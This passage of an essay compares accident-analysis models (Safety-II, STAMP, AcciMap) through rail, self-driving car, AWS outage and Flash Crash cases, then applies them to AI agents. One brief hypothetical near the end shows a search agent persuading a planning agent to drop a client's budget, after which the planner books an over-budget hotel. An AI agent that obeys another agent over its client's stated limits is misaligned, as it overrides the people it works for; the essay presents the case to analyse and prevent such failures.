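Leveson does, however, agree with Hollnagel that engineers currently explain accidents by linear chains of failures and look for a root cause. She disagrees mainly with his claims that they only react to events and regard people as a hazard. EUROCONTROL's Safety-I category is also very broad. It includes AcciMap and Leveson's own STAMP, along with Heinrich's dominoes, because analysts using any of them reason backwards from an accident to its causes.

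Leveson also considers "goes right" too vague to guide anyone. A factory can raise its output, so more goes right, while more of its workers develop repetitive strain injuries. EUROCONTROL's definition partly addresses this by counting only "intended and acceptable outcomes", which would exclude the injuries. But somebody must decide which outcomes are unacceptable, and Leveson's method starts with that decision.

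Leveson's most serious objection is that Safety-II relies on frontline staff to make up for bad design. Cooper cites a hospital study using FRAM in which 39 of the 40 sources of variation concerned staff behaviour. Leveson's example is the tubes that carry medicine, oxygen and liquid food to patients. If all the connectors are alike, a nurse can attach the wrong tube. A ward where nurses always notice in time will have an excellent record and may become overconfident. Connectors that do not fit one another would protect patients even when nobody notices.

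Leveson calls her alternative Safety-III, although she traces its main practices to the 1950s. Safety-III applies STAMP's control-based thinking to the design of the whole system, including its management.

| | Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it | Safety-II | Safety-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety means | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right | Freedom from losses that the people concerned find unacceptable |
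| Accidents happen because | Something fails | Everyday adjustments combine badly | Controls over hazards are inadequate |
| People are | Mainly a hazard | A source of flexibility | Able to adapt safely if the design allows it |
| Variation in how people work is | Harmful | Inevitable and often useful | Acceptable if the design keeps it from causing harm |

### Cooper's objection and the replies

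Cooper wrote in 2020 that Safety-II and related movements were a collection of untested propositions, and that no peer-reviewed evidence showed they reduced injuries. He found that, apart from FRAM, their supporters had no practical methods of their own and relied on conventional ones, so nobody could tell whether the new ideas or the old methods had produced an improvement. He also reported that since 1994 Australian construction companies had used positive performance indicators, which track actions taken to improve safety. Researchers rarely found a reliable link between these indicators and safety outcomes.

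Two of the hospital studies with objective measures appeared before Cooper's paper, so there was already some evidence for Safety-II when he wrote. But those studies measured drug use and cardiac arrests among patients, and Cooper was writing about injuries to workers, so they don't refute his argument.

One possible reply is that other approaches to safety lack evidence too. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) complained in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that all of safety science was stagnating for lack of empirical progress, and urged researchers to study work rather than accidents. The lack of evidence is a good reason to do more research, but a company would need evidence that a new programme is better before replacing one that works.

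EUROCONTROL argues that Safety-II makes improvement easier to demonstrate, because a very safe organisation has plenty of successes to count and almost no accidents. But if the laboratory halves its mix-ups from ten to five, its correct samples rise only from 99,990 to 99,995, so counting successes makes the same improvement harder to notice. It would be more useful to measure something common that makes mix-ups more likely, such as how often technicians have no time for the second check. Cooper points out that conventional safety programmes have used such indicators for decades.

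The best defence of Safety-II is that it supplements the older approach. EUROCONTROL recommends combining the two and keeping most existing methods. Leveson finds it puzzling that Hollnagel criticises those methods for 200 pages and then advises people to keep using them. But the white paper goes further, saying that organisations cannot manage safety "by imposing constraints on normal work". The incompatible connectors in Leveson's example are such a constraint, and they prevent a dangerous mistake.

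The two approaches can work together in the school kitchen. Somebody who watches a few ordinary lunches will discover that the cook sometimes uses yesterday's list, a practice no procedure mentions. The school can then change the system so that a late list no longer puts a new child at risk. Leveson still worries that Safety-II will take money and attention away from methods that work better. Watching lunches takes little of either, but her worry would be justified if the school stopped looking for hazards because lunch had always gone well.

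## Do different accident models find different causes?

If Hollnagel is right that what you look for is what you find, analysts who apply different models to the same accident should report different causes. Researchers have compared models on a train derailment, the Tempe crash and several other accidents. Most of the evidence concerns whether analysts find more factors with one method than with another. Less of it concerns whether those factors are real, or whether acting on them makes accidents rarer.

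### The derailment at Grayrigg

On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed on a set of points near Grayrigg, in north-west England. Points have two movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another, and metal stretcher bars hold those rails the right distance apart. All the stretcher bars had failed, one after another. A loose rail moved, and the wheels ran into a narrowing gap and climbed over the rails. All nine vehicles left the track. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously injured.

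Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found that three factors had combined. A joint on one stretcher bar had failed. The gap between a movable rail and its fixed neighbour was too wide, so passing wheels struck the other movable rail and shook the remaining bars loose. A local manager who had volunteered to inspect the track on 18 February forgot to check the points, and the records wrongly showed that he had checked them.

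Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, reanalysed the derailment using AcciMap, STAMP and the model that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau has used since 2002. The Australian model is a version of the Swiss cheese model with more neutral language and more room for technical faults. Underwood applied the Australian model and STAMP, and Waterson drew the AcciMap. Both worked from the RAIB's report, then checked each other's results and settled disagreements by discussion.

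| Does the analysis show... | Australian model | AcciMap | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| how the points failed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the missed inspection? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| weaknesses in how Network Rail, the track's owner, managed maintenance? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the circumstances behind senior managers' decisions? | No | Yes | Yes |
| how missing feedback affected those decisions? | No | No | Yes |
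| who was responsible for what? | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |

The three analyses therefore agreed on the main causes. They differed mostly in how well they explained managers' decisions. STAMP gave the fullest explanation, but it took about twice as long as either of the others and filled several documents, while the other two each fitted on one diagram.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both researchers relied on the same report. Waterson left the government row of his AcciMap empty because the RAIB had published nothing about it. Underwood could not tell whether changes at Network Rail since 2002 had made the railway more dangerous. The missed inspection appears in all three analyses because the RAIB had concluded that it mattered. That inspection might not have found the damage, since five routine checks between 14 January and 11 February had reported no defects even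 though a joint had failed again during those weeks. The damage may have been easier to see by 18 February, but the three analyses repeat the RAIB's conclusion without testing it. The study compares ways of arranging an investigator's findings, so it can't show what the RAIB would have found if it had used STAMP from the first day.

Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model can still support systems thinking, meaning the study of the whole system and the relationships among its parts. They reasoned that the Australian bureau's model adds to Reason's ideas without discarding any, so if it can cover a whole system, so can the Swiss cheese model it builds on. They added the condition that investigators should apply the Swiss cheese model through a detailed method rather than use the diagram alone.

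The conclusion depends mostly on that condition. The Australian bureau borrowed its chart's layout from AcciMap, and the researchers added a sixth level for the regulator. The chart with these additions shows that the Swiss cheese model can be extended, which Leveson could accept without changing her view of the slices.

### Eight methods and the Tempe crash

Britain has official bodies that investigate air, sea and rail accidents, but it had none for roads when Stanton, Salmon and colleagues wrote *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. They looked for a method that such a body could use, and applied eight methods to the Tempe crash, in which Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg. They then judged how many of Rasmussen's six system levels each method normally covers, and how many it covers of seven principles about accidents drawn from his work.

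| Method | What the analyst produces | Levels covered (of 6) | Principles covered (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Factors arranged by level | 6 | 6 |
| CAST | A control structure and its flaws | 6 | 5 |
| EAST-BL | Linked networks of people, tasks and information | 5 | 5 |
| Fault tree | A tree of possible causes | 4 | 5 |
| HFACS | Errors and conditions sorted into set categories, after Reason | 4 | 5 |
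| STEP | A timeline with a row for each person or thing | 4 | 5 |
| FRAM | Linked functions and how they vary | 4 | 3 |
| Bow-tie | Causes on the left of an event, consequences on the right | 3 | 4 |

AcciMap also did best on practical criteria such as ease of use, and the researchers recommended it. But Rasmussen devised AcciMap, so a test built from his levels and principles favours it, as Stanton and colleagues partly acknowledge. A test built from Hollnagel's principles might have ranked FRAM first. The scores are also expert judgements, as the RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) notes about the same comparison. They indicate where each method directs an analyst's attention, but they don't count the causes found.

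Where an analyst looks still affects which causes they find, though. The AcciMap of the crash included 19 organisations, people and other "actors", and 39 decisions, actions and events. The lack of national and international standards for testing automated cars appeared near the top, but the NTSB did not mention it in its statement of probable cause. An analyst drawing an AcciMap has a reason to consider such standards because the diagram has a row for them, whereas a bow-tie diagram gives no particular reason to do so. The researchers derived 21 possible recommendations from the map, from new testing laws to a fence along the central reservation.

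A longer list can still contain mistakes. Stanton and colleagues worked from a short preliminary report and news stories, and wrote that the car had identified the pedestrian on its third attempt. The NTSB's final report established that the car never classified her as a pedestrian. None of the eight methods would have prevented this error, because each depends on the facts the analyst puts in.

### Would another analyst find the same causes?

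When two analyses of an accident differ, the reason may be the method or the person using it. In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, a comparison by Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), separate analysts applied AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to one case, so a difference between the results could have come from the method or the analyst. To tell which, researchers need several people to use each method on the same material. They rarely do this, as Filho, Jun and Waterson noted in their comparison of four studies of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea.

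Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, tested AcciMap, CAST and a newer method, AcciNet, by comparing the results with an expert's analysis. They used signal detection theory to count both the factors that analysts correctly included and the ones they wrongly added.

Suppose an expert thinks that 40 of 100 possible factors contributed to an accident. Maya, a trainee, selects 45 factors, 28 of which are on the expert's list.

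| | On the expert's list (40) | Not on the expert's list (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Maya includes | 28 (70%) | 17 (28%) |
| Maya leaves out | 12 (30%) | 43 (72%) |

If Maya had picked 45 factors at random, she would have included about 45 per cent of each column, so she did much better than chance. But she missed 12 factors that the expert considered important, and a company that followed her advice might waste money on 17 others.

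Hulme and colleagues found that all three methods gave similar, moderate results, which they judged unsatisfactory. This is the most direct evidence on whether the factors in a systemic analysis are real, but it is still indirect because the expert's list is also a judgement. If Maya noticed something the expert had overlooked, the test would count it as an error.

The methods don't differ much in consistency either. Underwood and Waterson rated STAMP and the Australian model as moderately reliable and AcciMap as less so, but said this was only their opinion. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* reports a formal test of AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, which found no significant difference in how consistently analysts repeated their own work. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme and Stanton tested three methods for finding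 hazards in advance, including STPA, and found weak to moderate stability and accuracy in predicting risks.

*What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 articles from 1990 to 2018 that had applied AcciMap, HFACS, STAMP or FRAM. These articles show that people can use the methods on many kinds of accident, but they are little evidence that the methods are accurate, because analysts tend to fill in whatever diagram they start. Several researchers who favour AcciMap raised a similar worry in *Complexity theory in accident causation*. They applied AcciMap to 11 catastrophes and found signs of Rasmussen's principles, but wrote that the exercise had brought the method's capability into question.

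### Why practitioners seldom use systemic methods

For *Systemic accident analysis* (2013), Underwood and Waterson interviewed 42 safety professionals in ten countries, including nine full-time accident investigators and six researchers. Most of the practitioners had never heard of STAMP, FRAM or AcciMap. Only 23 per cent of practitioners said they kept up to date by reading research, whereas all the researchers who answered did. Five practitioners confused "systemic" with "systematic".

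The interviewees gave several reasons for staying with older methods:

- *Accountability.* Some 45 per cent said that the need to hold someone responsible affected how people analyse accidents. One investigator observed that managers who investigate their own departments are unlikely to examine themselves or their superiors.
- *Practicality.* Some 43 per cent thought that researchers had not designed the methods with practitioners in mind. Among human factors specialists the figure was 80 per cent.
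- *Proof.* Some 38 per cent wanted evidence that a method works. Consultants in particular needed one with a track record that clients would trust.
- *Time and money.* One investigator estimated that a lack of funds kept the team away from 14 out of every 15 accidents it ought to investigate.
- *Rules.* Employers, clients and regulators often dictate the method. Some accident databases also accept only categories that suit a chain of causes.

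The researchers chose people who were available, so the percentages may not hold for the profession as a whole, and practice may have changed since 2013. The reasons are still plausible, and some are good. It makes sense for a safety manager to save time by asking five whys about a minor incident and keeping a longer method for a serious one, but not to avoid a method because it might find causes in his own office.

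Training alone may not be enough. Underwood (2013), in *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, had six trainee investigators analyse a simulated accident with STAMP. The trainees found STAMP too hard to use and its diagrams inadequate. Six is a small sample, but their complaints are consistent with the time and paperwork that STAMP required at Grayrigg.

Practitioners want to see a method succeed in industry before they adopt it, but it cannot succeed there until someone adopts it.

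### Do accidents become rarer?

Underwood and Waterson argue that a better understanding of accidents should lead to better recommendations. That is reasonable, but an analysis makes a railway safer only if the factor it identifies is real, somebody proposes a remedy that works, and the company pays for it and keeps it in place. The studies of Grayrigg and Tempe stop at the analysis, and Hulme and colleagues call for more research to demonstrate that systemic methods are effective.

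Serious accidents are often too rare to provide a quick answer. According to figures that Stanton and colleagues cite, 85 people died in British aviation between 2011 and 2016, 79 of them in general aviation, which is mostly private and leisure flying. The rest of British aviation had six deaths in about five years.

Suppose a railway has a serious derailment once every five years on average, and a new method of analysis halves that rate. In the next ten years we would expect one derailment instead of two. But if the method achieved nothing, the chance of a decade without any derailment would still be

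e^−2 ≈ 14 per cent,

so a clean record would prove little. If the method did halve the rate, there would still be a 63 per cent chance of at least one derailment, after which people might decide that it had failed.

The railway would need about a century of data to distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence. Over that time it would expect 20 derailments at the old rate and 10 at the new one. The chance of 12 or fewer would be about 4 per cent if the method had no effect and 79 per cent if it worked. But by then the railway would have replaced its trains, signals and staff several times, so nobody could attribute the improvement to the method.

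Researchers could instead study 20 railways for five years each. They would have to choose at random which ones adopted the new method, because companies tend to change methods after a bad accident, and an unusually bad year will probably be followed by a better one whatever the company does.

The numbers are larger for roads, where about 1,700 people die in Britain each year. Chance alone would typically move that figure by about 40 (the square root of 1,700), so a fall of 10 per cent, or 170 deaths, would stand out. But Stanton and colleagues accept that a national body could investigate only a small share of those deaths, so its effect on the total might be slight and hard to separate from the effect of safer cars.

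As with the laboratory's mislabelled samples, it would be easier to measure a common problem that makes the rare accident more likely. Shell's count of leaks at Moerdijk was a poor choice of measure, but loose joints are closely connected with a derailment like the one at Grayrigg. A railway could randomly assign two methods of analysis to its maintenance districts and count the loose stretcher-bar joints inspectors found in each district over the following year.

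## Why do some software engineers say there is no root cause?

After a serious outage at a large website, engineers usually write a review, often called a postmortem, and in many reviews they name a root cause. Since about 2012, some engineers have argued against naming one, because complex software doesn't fail for a single reason.

### From hospitals to websites

John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, helped bring the argument from safety research into software. In *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, a 2012 post on his blog Kitchen Soap, he agreed with Cook that a complex system fails only when several causes combine, and concluded that "there is no root cause". He thought engineers want a root cause so they know which bug to fix, and managers want one so they have a quick answer and sometimes someone to punish.

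Some readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that the root cause of the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 was that the pilots held the aircraft's nose up in a stall when they should have lowered it. Allspaw replied that bad weather, frozen sensors and confusing instruments had also contributed, and that the pilots must have had a reason for what they did. Another reader reported that colleagues kept pointing to one action that would have prevented an outage and calling its absence the root cause. Those colleagues applied the counterfactual test correctly but wrongly assumed that only one factor could pass it.

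Allspaw also compared failure with success, noting that nobody asks for the root cause of a successful product. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, made the same comparison in *Root cause of failure, root cause of success* on his blog, Surfing Complexity. A reader replied that a team can work out why a particular release succeeded. If last year's release failed and this year's went well, "we tried it on a few customers first" may be a good explanation, even though the release also needed working computers and competent staff.

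### Asking "how?"

Allspaw argued against the five whys in *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014). In his example, a server failed because an engineer used an obscure part of the system wrongly. The engineer didn't know how to use it because a manager had not trained new engineers properly. These answers identify two people to criticise but give very little information about the server.

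He would ask the engineer how they wrote and tested the code, what compromises they made and how much time pressure they were under. The answers might lead to a safeguard that makes it hard to put such code into service by accident. In the interviews he recommends, the engineer first tells their story without looking at any data. The interviewer repeats the story to check it, then asks what the engineer saw, expected to happen and was trying to achieve at each critical moment.

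The example supports asking better questions, but another "why" question, such as "why did the tests miss this?", would also have led away from the manager. Leveson's analysts ask why an action made sense at the time, and Allspaw wants to know that too. In *Asking the right “why” questions* (2020), Hochstein pointed out that Hollnagel and Woods, whose research Allspaw draws on, thought it more important to understand *why* a system of people and machines does something than *how* it does it.

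### Interactions instead of causes

Nora Jones founded Learning From Incidents, a community that took up Allspaw's ideas. She regards an outage as a chance to compare how people think their organisation works with how it actually works, which is close to Hollnagel's distinction between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Courtney Nash, a researcher who quotes Jones in her talk *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022), argues for dropping the term "root cause" because it creates an artificial stopping point and can lead to blame.

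Hochstein goes further and objects to organising a review around causes at all. His *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) responds to a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that compares root causes to the roots of weeds. He agrees with the guide that accidents have many causes and that "operator error" is rarely an adequate explanation. But he thinks describing components as causes hides the real problem, that they interacted in a way nobody expected. Like Cook, he expects the next outage to involve a different combination of faults, and warns that repairs can create new problems.

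He also argues that every large system contains many unnoticed faults and keeps working because people and software compensate for them. He wants reviewers to find out how they do this and strengthen that ability, because removing root causes will not produce steady improvement.

The claim that there is no root cause is right that fixing a single fault does little, but it goes too far when many faults share a cause that can be fixed. Suppose a system has 200 hidden faults and any two of them can combine to cause an outage, which makes 19,900 possible pairs. Preventing only the pair that caused the last outage achieves almost nothing, and repairing one fault removes just 199 pairs, or 1 per cent. But suppose 50 of the faults got in because the company never tests its software under heavy load. If it starts doing so, and finds and repairs all 50, only 11,175 pairs remain, a fall of 44 per cent.

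### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing services such as servers and databases. Late on 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) describes as the company's most popular region. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

A program that uses DynamoDB first looks up its numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. AWS keeps these entries up to date automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into the address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains what went wrong:

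1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stopped it.
4. The second Enactor was now deleting old plans. It deleted the one that had just come back into use, which left DynamoDB's entry empty. This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time.
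5. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to step in.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order. Amazon named it the root cause. The problem then spread to other services, and the table shows the main stages.

| What was affected | Pacific time | What went wrong | How engineers ended it | What Amazon planned to change |
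|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Its address entry was empty | They restored the entry | Fix the race and block incorrect plans |
| Leases on physical servers | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Too many leases needed renewing at once | They limited incoming work and restarted some machines | Add tests of the recovery process |
| Network settings for new servers | 6:21 to 10:36 a.m. | A backlog delayed the settings, so new servers could not connect | They reduced the load | Limit new work when the queue is long |
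| Load balancers, which share out traffic | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Health checks failed on servers still waiting for settings, and automatic systems removed usable capacity | They switched off the automatic removal | Limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove |

A lease here is a record that a management program keeps for each physical server. The program checks every server every few minutes, and those checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases began to run out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew the leases, but the attempts timed out before they finished. It then queued more attempts and made no progress, a condition AWS calls "congestive collapse".

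Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the program can complete 100 renewals a minute, divides its effort equally among those in progress and abandons any that take longer than five minutes. If 300 are in progress, all finish in three minutes. If 6,000 are in progress, each would need an hour, so the program abandons them all. Engineers could complete all 6,000 in an hour by admitting 300 at a time. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers tried several measures before limiting the incoming work at 4:14 a.m.

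### What the race condition explains

The whole outage would not have happened that night without the race condition, so the race condition passes the counterfactual test. The defect was in Amazon's software before anyone investigated, and a different accident model would not have removed it. This counts against the claim in Allspaw's 2014 post that investigators construct causes and that "there is nothing waiting to be found".

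The race condition doesn't explain why the disruption lasted so long. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m., less than three hours after it failed, but Amazon says the event ended at 2:20 p.m. About four-fifths of the 14½-hour disruption therefore came after DynamoDB was reachable again.

One failure in the first three hours fits Hochstein's description of unexpected interactions. Amazon had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. That night the system responded with invalid answers, so the bypass did not activate and the site locked out legitimate customers who wanted to report problems.

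The race also doesn't explain why so many services depended on DynamoDB. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a September 2015 failure in the same region that also spread to services relying on DynamoDB. Fixing the 2015 fault could not have prevented the 2025 race, but a reviewer who looked at both outages would have a strong reason to examine that dependence.

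Amazon reveals little about the decisions behind these weaknesses. It doesn't explain why the Enactor checked a plan's age only once, or why nobody had prepared a recovery procedure for the leases. Allspaw's interview questions would help here. Still, the company acted on more than its root cause, since three of the four sets of changes in the table are unrelated to the race. In its policy for AWS public summaries, it also promises to include the "factors that contributed to the issue", which is broader than a root cause.

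### What thousands of incident reports show

Nash started the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) to collect public reports of software failures. Its first report, in 2021, covered 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* records that only about a quarter of the reports used root cause analysis or at least named a root cause. Nash regards root causes as misleading, but Verica, the company she worked for, treated the same figure as a failing in its press release, saying that only a quarter "took the time to identify the root cause".

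By the 2022 report, the database had grown to nearly 10,000 incidents. Verica announced that root cause analysis was in decline, because the number of reports that used it had not grown in proportion. This is weak evidence that companies had changed their minds, because the database includes tweets, status updates and news articles as well as full reviews. Adding more short updates would lower the share even if no company had rejected root causes. USENIX, an association for computing professionals, also noted that public reports are not necessarily unbiased or complete.

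The VOID has better evidence on recovery times. Many companies track the mean time to resolve an incident, or MTTR, and hope to see it fall. In the 2021 data, 53 per cent of incidents ended within two hours as far as outsiders could tell, but a few lasted much longer, and those few can raise the mean far above the typical time. If nine outages last an hour each and a tenth lasts 31 hours, the mean is four hours.

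In a 2022 study, researchers tested the measure by simulating a 10 per cent cut in the length of incidents and comparing the average lengths in random samples with and without the cut. CSO reported that the average did not fall reliably and rose in some comparisons.

Suppose a company's outages last four hours on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of eight hours. The company has 50 outages in each of two years, and better tools make every outage in the second year 10 per cent shorter than it would have been. The second year's average still has roughly a 40 per cent chance of being higher than the first's. The company would need about 2,000 outages in each year to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the average fall. A manager therefore can't use MTTR to find out whether a new style of review is working.

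### Bugs still need fixing

Nash shares Cook's view that the same combination of flaws is unlikely to recur. That view fits software poorly, because companies run identical copies of a program in many places, and a race condition that occurred in one could occur in another. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

People can also use "there is no root cause" as an excuse for not reaching a conclusion. A reader named Neil told Allspaw that he agreed but would not know how to apply the advice, because Neil's employers had more basic problems, such as a measurement that nobody was watching. Allspaw replied that the way to start is to ask better questions, and recommended a guide to interviewing. Better questions would help Neil find out why nobody was watching the measurement, but somebody would still have to assign a person to watch it.

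Dave Snowden developed the Cynefin framework, which distinguishes ordered situations from complex ones. In a post for The Cynefin Co, he criticises both people who would abandon root cause analysis because complex systems lack simple chains of causes and people who expect it to prevent all future failures. He says the method is sufficient in ordered situations. In complex ones, investigators need to do more, but the method still has value because even an entangled system contains some clear paths from cause to effect.

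The Amazon outage supports him, though it contains both kinds of situation. Engineers could trace the empty address entry to a few steps in two programs and correct them, but they could not have learned from those steps how the leases, network settings and health checks would behave during the recovery. Reviewers therefore have to apply his distinction to each part of an outage separately, and he gives no precise test for doing so.

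### What reviewers write instead

Nash suggests the term "contributing factors" instead of "root cause". She accepts that the new term will not stop people from blaming one another, but thinks it makes them more likely to look at the whole system. O'Reilly's *Understanding Cause and Effect* says that teams often find several factors and call them all "root causes" out of habit. That does little harm if they act on each factor.

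A review of this kind for the Amazon outage could list the single age check, the deletion of a plan in use, the leases' dependence on DynamoDB, the missing recovery procedure and the automatic removal of usable capacity, and name a person responsible for each. If it followed Hochstein's approach, it would also record how the engineers worked out that they had to limit incoming work, because they may need that knowledge again, whatever causes the next backlog.

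Nobody has yet shown that such reviews make outages rarer or shorter. In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, a talk published in 2024, Nash said she believed that companies that analyse incidents in depth have an advantage, but admitted, "I don't have the data to prove that yet." Verica had been less cautious on the VOID's website, promising that learning from people, processes and systems would make the next incident smoother. Jones's company Jeli, which sells software for analysing incidents, was one of the sponsors of Verica's 2022 report.

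Nash's best example is IBM, where a small unofficial project grew into monthly meetings that attract 200 people or more and led to the redesign of at least one system. The attendance is good evidence that engineers find the reviews interesting, but it can rise without any reduction in outages. She also recommends counting how many people and teams each outage occupies, which at least measures some of the disruption. Amazon's planned tests could provide more direct evidence if engineers deliberately create a backlog of leases and time the system's recovery.

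## Can these models explain failures of interacting AI systems?

Amazon owned both the Planner and the Enactors, so its engineers could read all the code and switch the programs off. A financial market contains thousands of programs with different owners, who keep them secret from one another. On 6 May 2010 such programs took part in the Flash Crash, in which American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

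### One crash, several culprits

Share prices were already falling on May 6, 2010, because of worries about Greece. In the afternoon the main indices, down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then rebounded, according to a summary reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The summary comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

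The staff's account, quoted in part by Mother Jones (2010), centres on one large order. They say an investor started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts. The contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, were worth over $4 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, then passed contracts back and forth. According to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders handled over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 p.m., about 49 per cent of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Orders to buy had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

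The two kinds of program could reinforce each other. Suppose, using invented figures, that traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, so the selling program sells 9,000 in the next. If high-frequency traders then resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 200,000 a minute, the selling program sells 18,000, although nobody new wants to buy. Both kinds of program are following their instructions, but the selling program's rule is flawed because it uses volume as a sign of demand.

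People who studied the crash emphasised different causes:

- *The seller.* Waddell & Reed, an investment company widely reported to be behind the order, replied that it was one of possibly 250 firms trading the contract that day, according to CNNMoney (2010). The CFTC's chairman testified that one sale made up about 9 per cent of E-Mini volume during the sell-off, NBC5 reported, and that there was no suggestion of wrongdoing.
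- *A spoofer.* In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. They said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, which establishes that he spoofed, but not that prices would have held without him.
- *High-frequency traders.* *The Flash Crash*, a study of their role, counted 15 of them among 11,875 traders in the E-Mini on the three preceding days, when they accounted for 34 per cent of the volume. They could clearly trade heavily without a crash. That doesn't show they were harmless on a day with a very large seller and few buyers.

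People blame the unusual order and the deliberate deception more than they blame the traders who were there every day, as Hart and Honoré would have expected. But all three could have been necessary parts of the same combination.

Even readers of the same official report disagreed about the cause. *Crash Cart*, a statement Chilton (2010) made as a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, blamed a badly timed trade, not a systemic issue, and said it could have happened to anyone. But if anyone could cause a crash with one clumsy trade, the market lacked a safeguard. Daly mentions that the industry was trying out circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. A pause gives buyers time to return, whether a clumsy seller or a spoofer started the trouble.

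Both Perrow's theory and STAMP explain this crash well. The market was complex and tightly coupled, and a trading pause loosens the coupling. An analyst using STAMP would also notice that the selling program did not use the price as feedback, which would have shown that it was selling too fast.

### What changes when programs learn

The selling program's rule can be stated in one sentence, but nobody can write down the rule that a large language model follows, because its developers train it on huge amounts of text instead of programming each response. Many companies now use these models as agents that browse websites, run code and send one another messages. These differences change the analysis in three ways.

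**Language models have no full specification.** Engineers could compare the Mars Polar Lander's software with its written requirements and find the missing rule, but there is no complete description of how a language model should behave. Leveson's main idea still applies, because her safety constraints cover the whole system. A hospital that doesn't know how its AI model works can still require that no patient receives more than a maximum dose. But working out what could cause an unsafe action is harder. An analyst can read what a train's computer will do when the wheel sensor shows zero, but has to test a language model, and the tests cover only the situations somebody thought of.

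Part of this gap is avoidable. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) complain that developers have widely abandoned the ordinary practice of writing down software requirements because they assume that machine learning is entirely new. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs on a test.) Even if a company cannot specify a model, it can specify what the product around the model must never do.

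**Copies share weaknesses.** Suppose one agent writes a company's payment instructions and makes a mistake in 1 of every 20. A second agent checks them. If it misses one mistake in ten, a wrong payment goes out once in

20 × 10 = 200 instructions.

But if the checker is a copy of the writer, it may misread an ambiguous invoice in the same way. If it misses eight in ten of the writer's mistakes, one instruction in 25 leads to a wrong payment. The copies are like the fuel depot's four safeguards that shared one float, except that no drawing of the system shows what the copies share. A control diagram has separate boxes for the writer and the checker, so the analyst has to add that they are the same model.

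Conventional software has this weakness too. Kroll and colleagues cite a case in which a faulty update to a popular security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Perrow's worry about hidden connections applies well to such cases.

**Agents can change one another's goals.** A faulty sensor can mislead an operator, but it can't persuade the operator to pursue a different goal. Suppose a travel company's planning agent asks a search agent for hotels within a client's budget. The search agent finds none and replies that comfort matters more than price. If the planning agent adopts that priority, it will book a hotel that exceeds the budget.

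In a STAMP diagram, commands go down and feedback comes up. In this system both are text, and a line of feedback worked as a command, so the diagram was wrong about who controlled the budget. The company could correct this by keeping the budget in an ordinary program that rejects any booking that exceeds it.

### Normal accidents in AI

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues built on papers by Maas (2018) and Chan (2021) that applied Perrow's theory to AI. They judged AI models to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected this to change, and it has, as developers now build teams of agents that act on one another's output.

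They also added two properties to Perrow's chart. *Availability* means almost anyone can obtain an AI model, whereas few organisations can build a reactor, so accidents could start in many more places. *Incompleteness* means a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy. They asked whether we would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time.

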